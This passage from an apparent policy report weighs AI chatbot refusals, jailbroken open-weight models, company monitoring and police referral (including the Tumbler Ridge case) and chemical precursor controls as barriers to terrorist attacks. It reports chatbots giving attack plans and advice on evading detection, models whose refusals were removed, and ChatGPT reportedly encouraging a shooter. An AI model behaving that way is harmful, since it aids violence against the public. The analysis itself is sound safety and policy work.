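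The other way is to count refusals in ordinary use, where trick questions are rare. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers resisted attack well but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The version that cut successful attempts from 86% to 4.4% raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though it needed about 24% more computing. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed much less computing. Per million conversations, the earlier version would add about 3,800 refusals, while the newer system would refuse about 500 times in total.

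Better engineering reduced both kinds of error at once, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fixed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals are inherently weak. However, Anthropic achieved those rates on narrow subjects. A classifier for conventional attacks would have to cover far more everyday questions, so it is unlikely to reach 0.05% while catching as many attackers.

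Developers can avoid part of the problem by judging the answer instead of the person. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began training its models to give what it calls safe completions, which help in general terms but leave out dangerous details no matter who is asking. This works best when the danger comes from a few specialized facts, as it often does in biology. It works less well for a plan like those GAO obtained, where a date, a road and a shopping list may each be harmless alone.

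An opinion article from Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should nevertheless take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, starting by hiring experts in terrorism. They could probably recognize dangerous combinations of ordinary questions better than a general safety team. The article adds that this is in the companies' own interest, because a major attack planned with AI could bring the heavy-handed regulation they want to avoid.

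### Models that hardly refuse at all

On April 22, 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried out AI models that had no working refusals. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research center funded by the Department of Homeland Security, ran the closed-door session with the House Homeland Security Committee. A Politico report, reprinted by the committee as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), describes the session.

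NCITE's researchers asked two models to plan an attack on the Washington celebration of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative Gabe Evans said the altered models also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

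The demonstration showed that people can get a model with its refusals removed, and several members found that alarming. It is much weaker evidence of how much such a model can help an attacker. GAO had experts assess its plans and sent investigators to the sites, but Politico mentions no check on whether the answers the members saw were correct. The nuclear example is especially weak because the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material.

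Altering a model can remove most or all of its refusals. The two altered models in the July pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in Tech Against Terrorism's October test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards in place and about three without them. Meta replied that it tests its models rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal use, but neither can stop someone who has already downloaded a copy from misusing it.

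Such models are also easy to find. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to track the growth of versions with weakened safeguards. In September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 pages there promoting uncensored models. The two counts don't give a growth rate, because they used different methods and one model can have many pages.

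The capability of these models matters more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with models whose weights companies keep private. They still lag, at least in hacking. Hadley cites a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights became public in July 2026. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Kimi K3 is also too large to run on a home computer, though someone with enough hardware could offer it as an online service. Removing a model's refusals can also make it perform worse at other tasks.

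Those limits offer less comfort for conventional attacks, since a model well behind the best may be good enough to plan one.

It is less clear that attackers have adopted these models. The House committee says NCITE's latest findings show extremists increasingly turning to them, but Kitson reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of extremist organizations using them, apart from one extremist chatbot. Both could be right if the interest comes mainly from individuals, or if people talk about the models more than they use them. Former Boko Haram members told Antonia Juelich they used ChatGPT, Claude and other mainstream products, presumably because those were convenient and worked well.

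Refusals by mainstream chatbots can stop some attackers as long as most attackers prefer those chatbots. Better refusals could change that preference. Hadley points out that an altered open-weight model has the qualities terrorists usually look for in a technology, since it is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can watch how they use it. An attacker willing to switch would lose only the best chatbot's advantage over the best model without refusals, even if the chatbot's refusals were perfect. That advantage will probably shrink as open-weight models improve.

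### Decisions before a model's release

A company can repair a chatbot's safeguards after a bad test, but it can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Hadley therefore wants developers to try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is very capable, Hadley suggests a controlled release or none. No major developer of open-weight models is known to have published such a test.

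Hadley does not want to ban open-weight models, which many organizations choose for their cost and privacy. Defenders of these models argue that open release lets more researchers look for flaws. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also takes a middle position, proposing tiers of access instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Any such system would need wide support to work. American rules alone would leave many capable models available, because Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, mainly publish open-weight models.

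Developers might also build models that lack dangerous knowledge. In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left hazardous biology out of the text used to train a small model. The model still lacked that knowledge after extensive attempts to teach it, and its other abilities did not appear to suffer, though it could still use the information if someone supplied it. This approach is promising for preventing biological attacks but seems close to useless against conventional ones, because no developer is going to exclude information as ordinary as road maps, concert dates and facts about hunting rifles.

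Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center pre-mortem, which came out a month before GAO released its results. It includes two hypothetical scenarios for a major attack and warns that companies must act now, as Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The pre-mortem also considers distributors, which is useful because the debate over GAO's tests has mostly been about chatbots that their own developers run. With an open-weight model, the company that hosts the files may be the only one still able to limit who gets them.

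Tech Against Terrorism also wants action where altered models are distributed, and asks governments to track these models as a major national security concern. Hadley would extend duties to companies that rent out the computing power to run them, which could check their customers' identities. These measures would make altered models harder to find and large ones harder to run, but would do little about a small model already saved to a laptop.

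## Would the company, the police or the public notice?

Unlike someone who runs an altered model privately on a laptop, a person who uses ChatGPT or Claude leaves a record on a company's computers. The company can act on that record even after its refusals have failed, so detection is a separate barrier from refusal. The police and the people around an attacker can also detect a plot, and in the past the people around the attacker have noticed most often.

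AI companies are new to spotting and reporting dangerous users. In the best-known case so far, OpenAI noticed an alarming user eight months before a mass shooting and banned her account, but did not tell the police.

### From a flagged chat to a knock on the door

Software usually scores conversations for signs of planned violence and flags the worst for a person to read. OpenAI said in August 2025 that if a user seems to be planning to harm others, the conversation goes to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. A friend or teacher would often know whether the user is a novelist, an angry teenager or somebody with a gun, but a reviewer has to work it out from the text and perhaps the account's history.

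If the reviewer is worried, the company can suspend the account. It can do this quickly and without anyone else's cooperation, but the user will learn that somebody has noticed. The user can then open a new account or go to another company.

The company must separately decide whether the danger justifies giving a private conversation to the police, and then work out which police force to call. It may know little more than an email address, a payment card and a rough location, and these may belong to someone else. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes hackers who used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use an AI model. In such a case, a referral based on the account alone could send the police to the victim of the theft.

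The police then have to find the person and decide what to do. They may have no crime to investigate yet, and an officer who visits may meet a polite teenager who says it was all for a story.

Barriers in a row usually favor the defenders, because an attacker must get past all of them. A warning is in the opposite position, because it fails if any one of these steps fails. Imagine that the software flags 80% of real plotters, reviewers take 70% of those seriously, the company refers half of the ones its reviewers worry about, and the police stop 60% of the people referred to them. None of these figures sounds terrible, but together they mean that the company's monitoring stops only about 17% of plotters. Perfect software would raise that to 21%. Referring everyone the reviewers worried about would raise it to 34%, which helps explain why the argument since Tumbler Ridge has been mostly about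 referral. (The percentages are invented, and no company has published real ones.)

### What GAO's tests can show about detection

GAO's investigators were able to continue until they had a plan from each platform. The one suspension Brinsa describes came after testing had ended, so the investigators had no reason to try to get around it.

GAO's summary lists denials, removed information and suspended accounts among the companies' responses but mentions no referrals to the authorities, so it is unclear whether any company made one. Even if none did, that would be weaker evidence of negligence than it sounds, because the investigators finished each test in under 12 working hours. A reviewer might reasonably take longer to read a conversation, consult a colleague and find the right police force.

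GAO designed the tests to find out whether a user could get a plan, so it stopped each one at about the point where detection would begin to matter. A real bomber would still have needed weeks to buy materials and build the bomb.

GAO could test this barrier too. After obtaining a plan, its investigators could keep the undercover account open for a month and record when, if ever, the company suspended it and whether anyone called the police. They would have to warn the FBI so that agents didn't waste time on an invented bomber, but government testers could arrange that more easily than most testers.

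### What the companies publish

Anthropic's September report is among the more detailed accounts of what a company's monitoring can find. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including conventional weapons development. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors. In one case, which Anthropic attributes to Russian espionage, its investigators identified more than 20 organizations the hackers had targeted. A company can evidently reconstruct a complicated operation from how people use its model.

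Those successes don't show that Anthropic would notice a lone attacker. A hacking campaign that runs for weeks produces far more suspicious activity than a few evenings of questions about a convention center. The cases include only people Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed. Anthropic also chose them because they were the most notable, and says they aren't typical.

Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The phrase sets no threshold, so a reader can't tell whether the police would be likely to contact a user who asked about car bombs.

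In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to law enforcement if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

Google's general policy on government requests for data, which covers far more than Gemini, lets the company give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples include bomb threats and school shootings. The company that makes Grok reserved a broad right in its 2025 privacy policy to disclose users' data for reasons such as safety. Both policies allow referrals but don't require them.

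United States law mostly lets companies decide whether to report a planned attack. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but it has no general equivalent for planned attacks. It does let communications providers disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less certain whether that duty applies to chatbots, because lawmakers wrote it for services that store what users post.

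### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Standard reported that eight people were killed and 27 injured. Soon afterward, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the shooter since June 2025.

According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's story, she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some thought they should, but management decided against it. The company banned the account. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had considered a referral and judged that the case did not meet its threshold.

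So the software and the reviewers did roughly what they were supposed to do, and the warning stopped when the company decided not to refer it. News outlets quote the threshold for referral differently. The Decoder reports that the company required a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan". If a threat had to be both credible and imminent, almost nothing the shooter typed in June could have qualified unless she had meant to act within days. The employees who took her seriously had a much better case if either was enough.

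The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI later disclosed a second account. Reporting from the autumn suggests that the chatbot's responses to her were worse than the first accounts implied. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT telling her, "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that in the months before the attack the chatbot advised her on 3D-printed weapons accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies. If any of those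 exchanges took place after June, OpenAI was still providing her with the service after banning her.

A phone call to the police in June would have given them eight months to intervene, and might have saved eight lives. But the RCMP said after the attack that officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. A referral would have added to what the police knew about someone already familiar to them. It could have led them to check again for guns, or only to make another visit with no result.

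### What changed after the shooting

OpenAI changed its policy within weeks. Ann O'Leary of OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that if the company came across the shooter's first account now, it would report it to the police. The chats are the same, so OpenAI must have lowered its threshold for referral or changed how it applies it. Canadian ministers who met company representatives that week called the meeting "disappointing".

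In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of failing to warn the police and of not delivering promised safety reforms. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the provincial government.

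That same month Sharma asked the federal government to amend Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Parliament would have to pass any amendment. The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI is contesting the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

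The dispute over documents matters beyond this case because OpenAI sets its own threshold for referrals, applies it in private and can change it without asking anyone. Nobody outside the company can judge whether the threshold is right without access to a sample of the cases it decided not to refer.

### The case against referring more people

Referring more users to the police, the obvious remedy after a massacre, is open to two objections. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* raises the question of how much corporate and government surveillance people should accept for public safety. Attackers are also so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag people who are not attackers.

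Take a chatbot with 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The software is excellent. It flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of everybody else. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and refer the worrying ones, using either a strict threshold or a loose one. (All these numbers are invented too.)

| | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
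| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Referred under a strict threshold | 70 | 1,000 |
| Referred under a loose threshold | 85 | 10,000 |

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people the software flags is a plotter, even though the software is right about 99.9% of harmless users. This base-rate problem arises because almost all users are harmless, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attackers.

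The reviewers make the referrals far more accurate. Under the strict threshold, about one referral in 15 concerns a real plotter, and many police forces would be glad of leads that good. Under the loose threshold, about one in 119 does. The company catches 15 more plotters than under the strict threshold, but it also refers 9,000 more innocent people to the police, or 600 for each extra plotter.

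The loose threshold may still be worth using, since 15 attacks could kill a great many people. But the police have to be able to handle the referrals. If they have the staff to investigate 2,000 people properly, they can look into everyone referred under the strict threshold, including all 70 plotters. Under the loose threshold they can investigate only a fifth of the people referred, and if they can't tell which ones to start with, they will find about 17 plotters. Real police forces would do better, because they can check names against criminal records and gun licenses, but they would have to do much better to find 70.

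Reports to the police also harm some innocent people. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. A photograph like his is easier to check than a stranger's state of mind. Someone who chats about violence may be a crime writer or a person with unwanted violent thoughts, and a visit from armed officers carries some danger.

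People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a therapist. If they expect the police to read these conversations, some will stop, including some whom talking might have calmed down. Therapists have faced this problem for decades. Since a California court ruling in the Tarasoff case in 1976, many American states have required or allowed therapists to give a warning when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That rule is fairly narrow, and it relies on the judgment of a professional who has met the patient, whereas an AI company's reviewer has not met the user.

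None of this rules out a lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in June 2025. By the time about a dozen employees are debating a single user, the software and the reviewers have discarded nearly all the false alarms. The base-rate problem is a strong argument against sending the police everything the software flags, but a much weaker one against referring the few cases that alarm experienced staff. The response could also be milder than a raid, which would reduce the harm from a mistake. For example, a company could pass a case to a specialist team that includes mental health workers.

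### How plots have come to light

*Building on Clues* (2010), by Kevin Strom and colleagues, examined 86 foiled and executed plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by law enforcement officers or the general public led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots. Tips from the public and from informants accounted for nearly 40%. The clues included suspicious documents, people watching a target, paramilitary training, and crimes that at first seemed unrelated to terrorism.

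Later research also points to ordinary people and ordinary police work. In 2014 Peter Bergen and colleagues at the New America Foundation studied 225 people in terrorism cases brought after the September 11 attacks. They found that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records had played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the cases. Informants, tips from families and communities, and targeted investigations played a much larger part. This is a discouraging precedent for mass monitoring, but the comparison is loose because the phone records showed who had called whom, while chat logs contain what the person wrote.

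Lone attackers often tell someone what they intend to do. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that 64% had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism. A 2021 US Secret Service study examined 67 averted school attacks. The plotters had usually told or shown someone what they planned, and fellow students often reported them.

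These shares cover only foiled plots, so they leave out the attacks that nobody noticed in time. If 80% of foiled plots come to light through the police and the public, they may still detect a much smaller share of all plots. The study of lone attackers shows how large the gap can be, because many of those people went on to attack even though someone close to them knew. A friend, like a company, can hesitate because the threat may be a joke, the police may overreact, and saying nothing is easier.

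### What planning with a chatbot hides

A chatbot removes some of these clues. In many American terrorism cases, investigators got their chance when a would-be bomber looked for help and found an informant or an undercover agent. Someone who can ask a chatbot how a device works has less need to approach a stranger who might be working for the FBI. The chatbot may also give advice on staying hidden. GAO concluded that at least one of the platforms had provided enough information to help a bomber avoid detection, according to ABC News.

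A plotter would still leave clues outside the chat. A bomber has to get materials, sometimes from shops whose staff may report a suspicious purchase. Someone also has to scout the target. GAO's investigators learned by checking that the target in one plan had high walls, which an attacker who relied on the chatbot's description would not have discovered until the day of the attack. The firearms plan would leave fewer traces than the bomb plans, especially if the attacker already owns a rifle and lives nearby.

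Whether attackers will still tell other people is harder to predict. They often talk because they are angry, lonely or hoping to impress someone. A chatbot can't meet all of those needs, but it is available at any hour and won't react with fear. The Tumbler Ridge shooter spent several days describing violence to ChatGPT, and it isn't known whether she would otherwise have told a friend. If some people now confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, only the company has the clue, and its referral policy matters more than it would if a friend also knew.

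The two effects could easily cancel out. If family, friends and the police used to notice half of all plotters in time, and a company's monitoring independently stops 17%, the share who escape notice falls from 50% to about 42%. But if planning with a chatbot gives away less to other people, so that they notice only 40% of plotters, the share who escape rises back to about 50%, and the company's monitoring has only made up for what its product helped to hide. Among plotters who use an open-weight model at home, with no company watching, 60% would escape notice, and the controls on materials and the guards at the target would have to deal with a fifth more of them than before chatbots existed.

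## Controls on bomb ingredients and chemical sites

An undetected plotter still needs ingredients to make a bomb. This obstacle matters for the two vehicle bombings in GAO's tests but hardly at all for the drone and firearms attacks. An attacker could steal the ingredients from a site that stores them in bulk, or buy them.

A federal program made theft harder until Congress let it lapse in 2023. Congress also ordered a program to control sales of one fertilizer in 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still hasn't finished it.

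### What the chemical facility standards required

In 2007 DHS set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). GAO describes how they worked in its September 2026 report on chemical security. Facilities had to tell the government if they held more than a set amount of any chemical on a list of over 300 dangerous ones. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the program, then decided which facilities were high-risk. By 2023 that group included about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities.

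Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for things like fencing, access, computer security and staff background checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order a facility to fix any problems they found.

The program addressed the risk that someone would release a chemical on the site, sabotage it, or steal it for use elsewhere. Only theft has much to do with a car bomb at a convention center. CFATS also did not control sales or transfers, as Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) points out. Someone who could buy what they needed from a shop might never have been affected by it.

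### How the program lapsed

Congress had only authorized CFATS for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer recess. The authority expired on July 28.

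CISA canceled its upcoming inspections. The roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says the agency can no longer make facilities report their chemicals or carry out their security plans. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Bloomberg Law that August that every day without CFATS created "greater and greater risk".

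Inspections and watchlist checks stopped at once on July 28. Companies that had paid for fences, alarms and guards still had good reasons to keep them, including protection against ordinary theft. Those protections probably weaken slowly, as equipment breaks and managers look for savings, which makes the lapse's effects hard to measure. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects, and GAO could not use the old inspection data because CISA no longer keeps them in a reliable form. GAO's report describes no attack with stolen chemicals since the lapse, which is reassuring, but such attacks were also rare before it.

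Several people have tried to bring the program back. In June 2024 Andrew Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee that would have set aside $70 million for it. Representative Laurel Lee tried to revive it through the annual defense bill, according to the compliance firm 3E. Even the chemical industry wants the rules back. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act* calls them an important tool against terrorism and mentions that they gave companies access to watchlist checks.

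None of this has worked. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew a planned update to the CFATS rules. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a specialist blog, noted that the administration had withdrawn 15 documents of various kinds in two weeks, so this may have been end-of-term tidying. DHS told GAO in August 2026 that it still lacked the legal authority to run the program, and there is no sign that Congress had restored that authority by early December.

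### Thirteen names in half a million

GAO's September report focuses on the old program's checks for terrorist links among people who worked at high-risk facilities. CISA officials, industry groups and the six chemical companies GAO interviewed all said losing those checks was the biggest problem since the lapse. A company can look up an applicant's criminal record, but only the government can check the name against the terrorist watchlist.

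CISA had vetted about 500,000 people, and 13 of them, or about one in 38,000, were on the watchlist. The vetting cost the agency around $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting what the companies spent. This seems cheap given what a determined insider could do at a large chemical plant.

But a match doesn't mean someone was planning an attack, and the watchlist contains only people the government already suspects. GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users. Such a person would pass a watchlist check and would probably have no reason to apply for a job at a chemical plant. The vetting program protects against a rarer and potentially much larger attack than the ones in GAO's bomb plans.

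GAO recommended that CISA work out ways for facilities to have their staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. CISA could draw on several other federal programs that already vet people for terrorist ties, including the one that issues identity cards to port workers.

DHS rejected the recommendation. It said that collecting people's personal details for voluntary checks would raise serious legal, privacy and cost problems, and that it would need a way to correct mistakes. These concerns are fair. Somebody could lose a job over a false match, and a voluntary program might attract far more than the 3,200 facilities in the old one, though GAO notes that CISA could limit its size. GAO acknowledged the problems but kept its recommendation, because it judged that the gap was a substantial risk and that companies can't close it by themselves.

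The rest of DHS's answer is weaker. It said that its existing help for facilities, including a voluntary program called ChemLock, met the intent of the recommendation, and asked GAO to mark the recommendation as implemented. ChemLock offers advice and training but no watchlist checks. In 2023 CISA itself said the voluntary program was no substitute for CFATS, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks*.

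CISA has also cut ChemLock since then. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency stopped most of its on-site assessments. Company representatives told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. One company recalled that when an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence, its CISA contact had brought together the fire department, the police and the railroad that owned the land next door. The company said it would not have known where to start without that person.

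### The fertilizer rule

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer that the mining industry also uses for blasting. Because CFATS didn't cover sales, Congress passed a separate law in December 2007 requiring DHS to regulate the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate to keep it from terrorists, according to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*.

DHS asked for comments in 2008 and published a proposed rule in August 2011. DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* explains that buyers and sellers would register with the department, which would screen them before giving them a number to use in each transaction. Sellers would also have to keep records and report any theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it, according to Greenhouse Management's *Proposed Ammonium Nitrate Security Program announced*.

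The rule has stayed a proposal ever since. In 2019 CISA released a partly redacted laboratory report and asked the public whether the proposed definition of ammonium nitrate covered the right products. In August 2024 the government's list of planned regulations, printed in the Federal Register, still listed the program at the "proposed rule stage". By September 2025, the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) had moved it to "long-term actions", a category for rules on which an agency expects no action for at least a year. No final rule is known to have followed.

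DHS has not given one clear reason for the delay, but the record suggests two. The first is the difficulty of writing a definition that covers dangerous products without burdening gardeners and farmers who buy harmless ones. DHS was still consulting on the definition 12 years after the law passed.

The second is money. DHS estimated in 2011 that the rule would cost between $300 million and about $1 billion over ten years, with a middle estimate of $670 million. DHS did not put a dollar value on the benefits, according to the Mercatus Center's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, because nobody could say how many attacks the rule would prevent.

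A break-even calculation can still show how many attacks the rule would need to prevent. The middle estimate of its cost works out at about $95 million a year. Federal agencies at the time valued a life saved at roughly $6 million, and the Oklahoma City truck bomb of 1995 killed 168 people, so preventing one such attack would be worth about $1 billion, counting deaths alone. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it prevented an attack of that size about once every 11 years. No bombing in the United States has killed that many people since 1995. The calculation leaves out injuries, damage and fear, as supporters could point out, but it shows why officials might hesitate.

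### How Europe controls sales

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers a range of precursor chemicals instead of a single fertilizer. It has two lists. Shops may not sell chemicals on the first list to the public above set concentrations, though a member country can issue licenses for some of them. Anyone can buy chemicals on the second list. Sellers have to watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals on either list.

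The United States has no federal rules this general. It regulates finished explosives, and some states have their own rules for ammonium nitrate, but for most precursors sold in shops it relies on sellers' judgment.

| | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to the public | Banned for some chemicals above set strengths, unless the buyer has a license | No general restriction |
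| Sales of restricted chemicals to businesses and farmers | Allowed once the seller has checked the buyer's identity and purpose | No general check; the registration plan for ammonium nitrate is unfinished |
| Suspicious purchases | Sellers must report them within 24 hours | Sellers may report them |
| Online marketplaces | Same duty to report | Encouraged to report |

American officials do encourage shops to report worrying purchases, and CISA's Office for Bombing Prevention and the FBI teach retail staff to recognize them. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Withdraws OBP ICR Reinstatement Request* (2026), in October 2026 CISA withdrew a request to renew approval for some of the office's forms. The approval had expired in August 2023, and CISA gave no reason for the withdrawal. This may matter little because the office isn't a regulator, but it is another small part of the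 controls that officials started to restore and then abandoned.

In 2018 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a study that DHS had requested on restricting access to precursors. It compared four broad options for retail sales: banning sales of the riskiest chemicals to the public, requiring a license, making sellers record each purchase in a registry, or keeping sales open and putting more effort into voluntary measures such as staff training.

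A ban stops the most purchases but takes the product away from every hobbyist and homeowner who uses it. A license lets honest buyers continue, but they must pay a fee, wait and pass a background check. A registry is less restrictive than a license because nearly everyone can still buy, but it mostly produces a record, which is of little use unless somebody reads it before the attack. Voluntary measures are the least burdensome, but they depend on an employee who may be busy, new to the job or worried about offending a customer.

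The panel recommended more support for voluntary measures, attention to online sales, and a much more rigorous analysis by DHS before any new rule. It didn't choose among the mandatory options. That caution was reasonable given how little anyone knew about the benefits.

### Do the controls prevent attacks?

There is little evidence on whether these controls prevent attacks. The EU's first regulation on explosives precursors applied from September 2014, but attackers still used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. The European Commission judged that the regulation had helped by reducing the amount of these chemicals on sale to the public and increasing reports of suspicious purchases, and it proposed tighter rules. The restrictions may have stopped some people while others got through, but nobody can count those who gave up because they couldn't buy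 the chemicals.

Individual cases at least show how a control can work. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas, though no law required it to. Agents found his plans for a bomb and his research on possible targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison.

In Germany in 2015, shop staff reported a purchase that worried them, and the police arrested a couple and found a pipe bomb. The authorities canceled a cycle race near Frankfurt. A court later convicted the man of explosives and weapons offenses but did not find it proved that he had planned a terrorist attack.

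Authorities can also fail to follow up on a report. Norwegian customs officers gave Anders Breivik's name to the country's security service in the winter before his attacks of July 2011, because he had bought something from a foreign chemical supplier. The service did little with the information, and he killed 77 people, eight of them with a bomb. An official inquiry concluded that the service could have become aware of him in time, but did not go so far as to say that the service could have prevented the attacks.

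### Lawful uses and substitutes

The usual objection to tighter controls is that nearly everyone who buys these products has a good reason. The ammonium nitrate rule would have affected farmers, landscapers, builders and miners. DHS estimated in 2011 that it would affect about 65,000 to 106,000 purchasers. Probably very few of them, if any, were terrorists.

The more serious difficulty is that when a government restricts one chemical, a bomber can look for another. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer in 2010 because insurgents were using it, but they kept using smuggled supplies and later used other materials. The newsletter *Control Plane* accepts that collecting materials is a separate hurdle from getting instructions, but warns that it is a low one for crude explosives because some of the materials are easy to find. This is a strong objection to the American plan, which focused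 on a single product for 19 years, and a weaker objection to the European one.

Chatbots could make it easier to substitute one ingredient for another. A beginner who couldn't get a product might once have given up, or tried something unfamiliar and failed. Now the beginner can get advice on what to do next, if a chatbot will answer. So controls on materials may be less effective against people who got past a refusal than they were against bombers in the past.

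Supporters of controls reply that even a restriction which a bomber can get around may force the bomber to do more things in public. Imagine that each attempt to buy something carries a 5% chance that the seller reports it and the police act. Someone who needs six purchases has about a 26% chance of being caught. If restrictions mean that the same person has to approach twelve sellers, the chance rises to 46%. The controls have then saved lives without making the materials impossible to get. (The numbers are invented. If the police follow up only half of the reports, the 46% drops back to 26%, which is roughly what went wrong in Norway.)

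This argument supports a duty to report more strongly than it supports a ban. It also suggests a reason to prefer formal rules, such as licensing, to the judgment of shop staff. A chatbot that gives advice on avoiding the police, as both platforms in the bomb-planning tests did, may also help a buyer sound convincing to a shop assistant, but it can't issue the buyer a license.

### How much the barrier can bear

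In the earlier invented example of 1,000 would-be attackers, weak refusals and ordinary detection leave 450 people who still need materials. If controls stop four in five of them, 90 get what they need. With strong refusals, only 10 would. For controls alone to bring the number down from 90 to 10, they would have to stop 440 of the 450, or nearly 98%.

No precursor control is likely to come close to that, because there are so many lawful buyers and substitutes. Halving the number who succeed is a more plausible aim. It would cut the expected attacks in that example from 5.4 to 2.7, which is worthwhile but still leaves more than four times the 0.6 expected with strong refusals. The gain would be smaller if some of the people who couldn't make a bomb used a rifle instead, as they easily could in the United States.

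These controls therefore provide some protection but can't be relied on for much more, and the American ones are weaker than the European ones. Restoring CFATS and its watchlist checks would be a cheap way to protect against an insider at a chemical plant. But a rule requiring shops and online sellers to report suspicious purchases would probably do more to stop someone following one of GAO's car bomb plans. The rule would cover more than one product and leave most lawful buyers alone, but the police would need enough people to read the reports.

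## Protection of substations, crowded buildings and the airspace above them
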